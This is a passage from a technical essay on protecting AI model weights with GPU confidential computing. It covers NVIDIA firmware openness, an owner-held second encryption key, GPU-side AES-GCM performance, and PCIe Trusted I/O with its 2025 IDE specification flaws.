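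Secrecy hinders independent researchers more than it hinders the attackers who matter here. Someone who steals the weights of an expensive model probably has the money to reverse-engineer firmware, and they don't need a GPU to obtain the GSP's images, which come with the driver. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list encrypted firmware among Hopper's features, which would make reverse engineering harder for any image that NVIDIA does encrypt. Independent researchers have smaller budgets, and the law and their employers limit what they may do.

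Intel and AMD, NVIDIA's partners in this system, have been more open than NVIDIA. Intel publishes the source of the TDX module, the software that manages its confidential virtual machines, and AMD has published source code for its SEV firmware. Google's security teams reviewed AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel TDX in 2023, with both companies' cooperation, and Google published the results. Gu and colleagues cite these reviews, among others. NVIDIA has not opened the copy engine or SEC2 to this kind of scrutiny, although its forum reply in *About CE and SEC2* offered to add specifics to its documents on request.

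There are several options between the present state and full publication:

| Option | What customers could check | What they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts review the source under a non-disclosure agreement and publish a summary | Who reviewed which version, and what they looked for | The reviewers' skill, and everything outside their scope |
| Outside experts rerun NVIDIA's proofs under the same terms and publish the theorems | Which properties hold for which version | The experts, and the parts without proofs |
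| NVIDIA publishes the source and proofs of a few small components | The proofs themselves | The rest of the firmware and the hardware |
| NVIDIA publishes all the GPU's firmware | All of the code | The hardware |

The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, already runs a scheme for reviewing firmware under non-disclosure agreements. Approved security firms examine a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report with a hash of the version they examined. A customer's verifier could then accept only GPUs that run a reviewed version, provided NVIDIA made the hashes in its attestation reports comparable with the published ones.

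Rerunning proofs would take less work than a full review, because the tools would check the code and the experts would review the conditions beside each function, which are far shorter than the code. This works only for components that NVIDIA has written in SPARK or a similar language.

Publishing the source of three components would help customers the most for the least disclosure: the SPDM responder, the code that signs attestation reports, and the code that loads session keys into the copy engines. They are small compared with the resource manager and reveal little about how the GPU schedules its work. A version of the responder is already public. NVIDIA would also have to make its builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the file that NVIDIA signed. A customer could then check that the proof applies to the published source, that the source compiles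 to the signed file, and that the file's hash matches the one in the attestation report.

All these arrangements have to keep up with NVIDIA's releases. A human review covers one version and starts to go out of date with the next driver. Proofs are easier to keep current because tools can recheck them after each change, and NVIDIA could require a successful check before signing the firmware.

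## Decrypt weights in GPU code, or encrypt the PCIe link in hardware

Verified AES-GCM code protects only the data that the closed CUDA library passes to it. Two designs would keep the weights secret in transit without relying on that library. In one, the model's owner encrypts the weights under a separate key, and a program on the GPU decrypts them. In the other, hardware in the CPU and the GPU encrypts traffic on the PCIe link, so the driver no longer has to. An operator could try GPU decryption on an H100 today, but link encryption needs newer hardware and software.

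### Encrypting the weights under a second key

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes six security measures, one of which is to keep weights encrypted until a server loads them onto a GPU. An attacker who broke into the host or its storage would then find only ciphertext. OpenAI also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so owners could encrypt weights for particular GPUs.

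Someone could build part of this on an H100 with ordinary CUDA functions:

1. The owner splits the weights into chunks of, say, 16 megabytes and encrypts each one with AES-GCM under a key K, on a machine that the owner controls.
2. The CVM fetches the ciphertext and copies it to the GPU.
3. A GPU program receives K, checks each chunk's authentication tag and decrypts the chunk in place, inside the protected region.
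4. The program erases K.

Because step 1 happens in advance, speed hardly matters, and the owner can choose whichever AES-GCM implementation has the most complete proof. The owner can also guarantee unique IVs by numbering the model's chunks (8,750 for a 140-gigabyte model) and using the numbers as IVs. Every later load sends the same ciphertext, so an attacker's advantage against K stays at about 2^−63 however often servers load the model, whereas a session key encrypts new data on every load. The owner needs a new key for each new version of the model, so that no IV repeats under the same key.

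The host could still swap two chunks or supply an old version of the model. To prevent this, the owner can include the model's version and the chunk's number as associated data, and the GPU program can check both.

On an H100, the second key adds a layer to NVIDIA's encryption. CUDA still encrypts the owner's ciphertext, because the H100 admits only encrypted copies to the protected region. The owner's layer makes any mistakes by the driver much less serious. If CUDA repeated an IV, the host would learn only the XOR of two pieces of ciphertext, which is useless without K. If CUDA put its input into the bounce buffer without encrypting it, the host would see only ciphertext it could already read from the disk.

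Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024), in *Fastrack*, proposed a second key, shared between the user and the GPU, mainly to save time. The CVM passes on the user's ciphertext instead of decrypting and re-encrypting it. They wrote the GPU's half as CUDA programs and tested it on an H100. But they do not explain how the ciphertext would get past the H100's access rules without CUDA's extra layer, so production systems may not get the full speed-up.

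The ciphertext also cannot go straight from a network card to the GPU. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that would allow this, as incompatible with confidential computing.

### How the key reaches the GPU

In the simplest method, the owner releases K to the CVM after attestation, and the CVM copies it to the GPU like any other data. CUDA then has to protect one 32-byte message instead of 140 gigabytes of weights, but anyone who decrypts that message can decrypt the whole model. K is also briefly in the CVM's memory, where an intruder could take it.

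Wang and colleagues instead use a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the user and the GPU. This is difficult because a newly loaded GPU program has no secret of its own. The program needs an unpredictable number *b*, but CUDA's random-number library generates numbers from a seed, which would normally come from the CPU. Anyone who can read the seed as it crosses PCIe can compute *b* and then the shared key.

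The owner must also know that the public value B came from the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation report covers the firmware but not the programs that CUDA loads afterwards, so the owner can't use it to verify B. An intruder in the CVM could send their own B and read everything the owner then encrypted for the GPU. Wang and colleagues describe no connection between the key exchange and attestation. They argue that sharing the GPU's key with the user does not weaken security, because the CVM already knows the key and the user controls the CVM. That is reasonable under their threat model, which trusts the CVM and its drivers.

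OpenAI's proposal goes further and would need firmware support. The H100 has a fused identity key, but according to Gu and colleagues only SEC2 can access it, and the GPU uses it for attestation. NVIDIA could have the firmware create a separate encryption key pair at start-up and include the public key in the signed attestation report. The owner would check the report and encrypt K with the public key. The CVM would then deliver K without being able to read it.

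### What the driver still controls

The CUDA driver loads the program that uses K, wherever K comes from. Gu and colleagues describe how the driver copies a program's machine code into GPU memory and, at launch, tells the GPU where to find it. A compromised driver could load a different program that sends K back. It could also wait until the genuine program had decrypted the weights, then copy them out with an ordinary CUDA call.

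A second key therefore protects against errors in the driver's encryption, but not against an attacker who controls the driver. Removing the CVM from the trusted computing base would require the GPU to check every program before running it, release K only to approved programs, and prevent plaintext weights from being copied out. Researchers have explored such designs on other chips. For example, Graphcore's experimental extensions for its AI processor were meant to work even with CPUs that have no confidential computing, whereas NVIDIA's design requires a CVM.

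### How fast a GPU can decrypt

The H100's copy engines have AES circuits, but its compute cores have no AES instructions that CUDA programs can use. A program has to implement AES with ordinary arithmetic or table lookups. Decrypting 140 gigabytes of weights takes about two trillion S-box substitutions, which a GPU can do quickly because each keystream block can be computed independently.

Authentication was the slow part for Wang and colleagues. They measured the time to send one batch of data for each of three models, an image classifier (ResNet50), a graph network (GraphSAGE) and a recommendation model (TTNN):

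| Model | PCIe transfer | GPU decryption | GPU authentication | CPU encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.31 ms | 0.07 ms | 1.13 ms | 2.44 ms |
| GraphSAGE | 2.1 ms | 4.2 ms | 13.4 ms | 12.98 ms |
| TTNN | 2.19 ms | 4.19 ms | 21.89 ms | 22.07 ms |

The paper describes AES-GCM's authentication as inherently sequential. Its design splits each input into 16 pieces, each with its own tag, so the GPU can check them in parallel. This cut authentication time by up to a factor of 16 and increased the data sent by about 0.5%.

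But AES-GCM doesn't force this choice. The rearrangement of GHASH that speeds up CPU code also lets two processors each compute half of it. For four blocks:

GHASH = (X1·H^2 XOR X2·H) · H^2 XOR (X3·H^2 XOR X4·H)

Each bracket needs only its own half of the message, and one extra multiplication joins the two. A GPU could divide a message among thousands of threads this way and still produce a single ordinary tag. Separate tags remain useful for weights because they let the program check and decrypt one chunk at a time, without keeping a second copy of the model in GPU memory.

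These measurements give a rough estimate for weights. Without confidential computing, 140 gigabytes cross PCIe in about 2.5 seconds. If decryption and authentication keep the same proportions to transfer time as in the table, and splitting makes authentication 16 times faster, the GPU would need between 1 and 6.5 seconds to decrypt and authenticate the weights. On an H100, this would add to the time taken by CUDA's own encryption. Wang and colleagues had only one H100 and didn't test language models or weight loading.

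Two other techniques can reduce the delay from decrypting and checking data. The GPU can compute the keystream while the ciphertext is still in transit. It can also start computing on decrypted data before checking the tag, and discard the results if the check fails. Wang and colleagues use both. The second is a poor idea for weights, because a program might release results computed with altered weights before the check finishes. It also saves little time, since a server normally loads the weights once and uses them many times.

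Encrypted transfers are slower for programs that keep weights in unified memory. Yang and Jog found in *LÆGIS* that the UVM driver uses the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions and encrypts only 1.3 gigabytes per second, so 140 gigabytes would take almost two minutes. They propose storing an explicit IV for each 2-megabyte page in the GPU's protected memory. The CPU could then encrypt pages early and in any order, because the CPU and GPU would no longer need to keep their IV counters synchronized. In simulation, this made programs 2.22 times faster on average with the driver's default settings. The design still relies on the driver to encrypt, and a proof would have to show that no stored IV ever repeats under the same key.

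### Whether anyone can verify the GPU program

A decryption program is small and regular, which makes it well suited to formal proof. Thread i reads ciphertext block i, XORs it with E(J0 + 1 + i) and writes the result as plaintext block i. The whole decryption is correct if thread i computes the right block for every i and no thread writes where another reads or writes. Tools such as GPUVerify, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, check the second condition. The authentication code is harder to verify because the threads have to combine their partial results, but they do so with XOR, which gives the same result in any order.

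The program must also check the tag before it decrypts and erase K afterwards. It shouldn't use key-dependent table lookups, which could leak the key to another program on the GPU. The S-box can be written as logic operations instead. Wang and colleagues leave such side channels outside their threat model.

A proof about the source code would still have to rely on NVIDIA's compilers, which translate CUDA code into an intermediate language called PTX and then into machine instructions. NVIDIA does not fully document what those instructions do. If an application supplies PTX, as Gu and colleagues' test program did, NVIDIA's closed driver translates it into machine instructions when it loads the program. An owner can avoid this by shipping machine code, and can then test that exact file against a verified CPU implementation. Gu and colleagues also mention earlier research that uses static analysis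 to check GPU programs when they load. No one seems to have published a proof of AES-GCM code for a GPU.

### How a GPU gains access to private memory

Trusted I/O, a newer set of hardware features, lets a CVM give a device access to its private memory after checking the device. It combines SPDM, which authenticates the device, as it does on the H100; IDE, which encrypts the PCIe link; and TDISP, which governs when a device may access private memory.

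Each side also needs a trusted component. On the CPU side it is the TEE Security Manager (TSM), a role that Intel gives to the TDX module and AMD to the firmware of its security processor. Inside the GPU it is the Device Security Manager (DSM). The host passes messages between them but cannot forge them. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The TSM opens an SPDM session with the GPU's DSM and checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements.
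2. The TSM sets up IDE keys at both ends of the link and sends the GPU its keys through the SPDM session.
3. The TSM asks the DSM to lock the GPU's configuration. If the host later changes a locked setting, the GPU's interface goes into an error state and stops handling the CVM's data.
4. The CVM receives the evidence, including a report on the locked configuration, and decides whether to accept the GPU.
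5. If it accepts, the TSM tells the DSM to start, and the CPU lets the GPU reach the CVM's private memory.

To load weights, the copy engine then sends a read request for an address in private memory. In Intel's version, TDX Connect, a marker called the T-bit shows that the request comes from a trusted device. The CPU's input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks every address a device uses, confirms that this GPU may read the page, using address translations that the TDX module controls. In AMD's version, SEV-TIO, the IOMMU keeps a Secure Device Table that records each device's security status. The CPU decrypts the page with its memory key and encrypts the reply with an IDE key, and the GPU's PCIe hardware decrypts the reply.

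According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them should pass the encrypted traffic through. The switch doesn't need the keys, but it uses the packet header to route each packet, so IDE leaves most of the header readable. Someone watching the bus can still see which addresses the GPU reads and how much data it reads.

IDE also uses AES-GCM, so the limits on IVs and keys still apply. If each packet carries 256 bytes, a 140-gigabyte load takes about 550 million messages. At the full speed of 55 gigabytes per second, a 32-bit counter would run out in 20 seconds, but IDE's 64-bit counters would last more than 2,000 years. The TSM still has to replace the keys periodically, because an attacker's advantage would reach 2^−40 after about two hours of continuous traffic at that speed.

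### What the driver no longer does, and what else must be trusted

With Trusted I/O, CUDA no longer has to encrypt weights through OpenSSL, and a single CPU core no longer limits loading speed. The bounce buffer is no longer needed, and the driver and the copy engines no longer have to keep IV counts for bulk data. The driver could also keep its command queues and completion signals in private memory, which would fix several of the weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found. They also point out that with software encryption, programmers have to decide which data to protect and may miss some. IDE protects every packet in an encrypted stream.

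In exchange, the trusted base gains the device-handling code in the TDX module or AMD's firmware, the IOMMU, the IDE hardware in the CPU, and the DSM and IDE hardware in the GPU. A GPU with faulty firmware can read only what the CVM has put in shared memory when bounce buffers are used, but with Trusted I/O it can read any private memory that the CVM has opened to it, which may include data that no GPU program needs. The CVM should therefore give the GPU access to as few pages as possible.

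IDE makes formal verification harder for outsiders. Today an operator can replace OpenSSL with verified code, but cannot replace an AES circuit in a Xeon or EPYC processor. The methods for proving an AES circuit correct would work for IDE, but only the manufacturers have the designs.

| | Driver's encryption | Second key and GPU program | TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What encrypts the weights for the link | OpenSSL, which CUDA calls | The owner's software, in advance, then CUDA again | PCIe hardware in the CPU |
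| Who could prove that encryption correct | Anyone, for the cipher | The owner, for the inner layer | Intel or AMD |
| What decrypts the weights on the GPU | Copy engine | Copy engine, then a GPU program | PCIe hardware in the GPU |
| Who could prove that decryption correct | NVIDIA | Anyone, for the program's source code | NVIDIA |
| Could an intruder in the CVM get the weights? | Yes | Yes, through the key or the GPU | Yes |
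| Works on an H100 | Yes | Yes, with custom software | No |

### Three flaws in the IDE standard

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in IDE. Intel employees Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma found them (The Hacker News, 2025). The flaws are in the specification, so a manufacturer could follow it exactly and still build a vulnerable product. In all three, the attacker uses genuine encrypted packets and changes when they arrive.

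**Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612).** PCIe restricts which packets may overtake others, but a receiving port may not detect when an attacker breaks these rules. Suppose the GPU writes a result to the CVM's memory, and the CPU then reads a GPU register to check whether the result is ready. PCIe forbids the reply to that read from overtaking the result. If the attacker delays the result and lets the reply through, the program reads stale data.

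**Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613).** Each PCIe read request carries a number called a tag, which is unrelated to AES-GCM's authentication tag. Suppose the GPU requests a block of weights with tag 5, and the attacker holds back the reply until the request times out. The GPU later reuses tag 5 to request another block. If the old reply then arrives, the GPU may accept it as the new block.

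**Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614).** When the CPU changes an encrypted stream's keys or purpose, it has to clear out packets still in transit. Otherwise, a delayed write from before the change can take effect afterwards, perhaps after the GPU has moved to a different CVM.

AMD rates the reordering flaw 1.8 out of 10 (low severity), on the assumption that an attacker needs high privileges. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* describes the attackers as local or physical. The score understates the problem for confidential computing, because IDE is meant to stop an attacker who controls the server and can reach the bus, but it is reassuring for an ordinary server.

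The main danger to weights is corruption. A redirected reply could replace one layer's data with another's, and the GPU would compute with the wrong data. An owner who also used a second key would catch this, because the chunk number in the associated data would not match. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* reports a warning that the flaws could eventually lead to data leaks or higher privileges.

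CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected, without giving NVIDIA's reasons. An unaffected GPU does not make the link safe, because the CPU also receives packets. The affected processors include some Intel Xeon 6 models and AMD's EPYC 9005 series, according to SC Media.

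PCI-SIG has drafted a correction called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" for versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 products. Users need firmware updates to get the fix. The CERT Coordination Center warns that operating systems and applications may not notice an attack, because IDE works below them.

### What a proof about IDE and TDISP would have to include

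Proving that an IDE engine computes AES-GCM correctly would not have revealed any of these flaws, because every packet involved has a valid tag. Finding them requires a model of the whole exchange, like the Tamarin models of SPDM, with an attacker who can delay packets for any length of time.

The flaws a model can reveal depend on how much detail it includes. A model with key changes and delayed messages could reveal the delayed-write flaw, but it would miss the timeout flaw unless it also included devices that give up waiting and reuse request numbers. Researchers often leave out such details to make the proof manageable.

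A proof about TDISP should show, among other things, that the GPU the CVM accepted is the one that holds the IDE keys, that the host cannot change a locked setting without stopping the interface, and that no packet from an earlier session takes effect in a later one. The published proofs about SPDM cover only the handshake on which TDISP builds, and there does not seem to be a published formal analysis of IDE or TDISP. Outsiders could start such an analysis with the device-handling code in Intel's published TDX module.

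### What NVIDIA's systems do now

In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present bounce buffers and TDISP with IDE as two ways to connect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to a CVM. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month describe only bounce buffers, for the H100, the Blackwell B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. A chip may therefore be designed for link encryption before any released driver uses it.

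Later evidence points the same way, including Gu and colleagues' reading of the driver 590 notes and the OpenSSL calls that Asad and Grunseid counted with driver 595. Yin and Wang (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026) tested the newer B300 and found that the GPU multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but language-model serving lost 13–27% of its throughput. They attribute the loss to the connection between the CVM and the GPU, where running several copies at once is no faster than running them one after another. Both work at Phala, which sells confidential-computing services.

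Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication. Gu and colleagues report that the kernel's developers plan to add more Trusted I/O support in later versions. An operator needs a CPU, firmware, host kernel, guest kernel, GPU and driver that all support Trusted I/O.

A large copy can also help test which method a system uses. If none of the data passes through OpenSSL, the driver isn't encrypting it there, which could mean that IDE is on or that nothing is encrypting the data. The CVM has to confirm from the TDISP evidence that it accepted the GPU and that the link is encrypted.

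Blackwell improves protection elsewhere, for example on NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the Blackwell B100 also encrypts the memory inside the GPU package, but NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package and easier to reach.

NVIDIA's next generation is Vera Rubin. In its largest systems, the NVL72 racks, the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C, a direct connection between chips, instead of PCIe. IDE does not apply to that link, and neither TDX Connect nor SEV-TIO applies to Vera, which is an Arm processor. When NVIDIA announced the racks in January 2026, it said that their confidential computing covers the CPU, the GPU and NVLink. NVLink-C2C carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second in both directions combined, far more than software on the CPU could encrypt, so any encryption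 on it has to be in hardware. To judge that encryption, customers would need to know which cipher it uses, which component holds the keys and whether the attestation report shows that it is on. Rubin GPUs in servers with Intel or AMD processors still connect over PCIe, so TDISP and IDE still apply to them.
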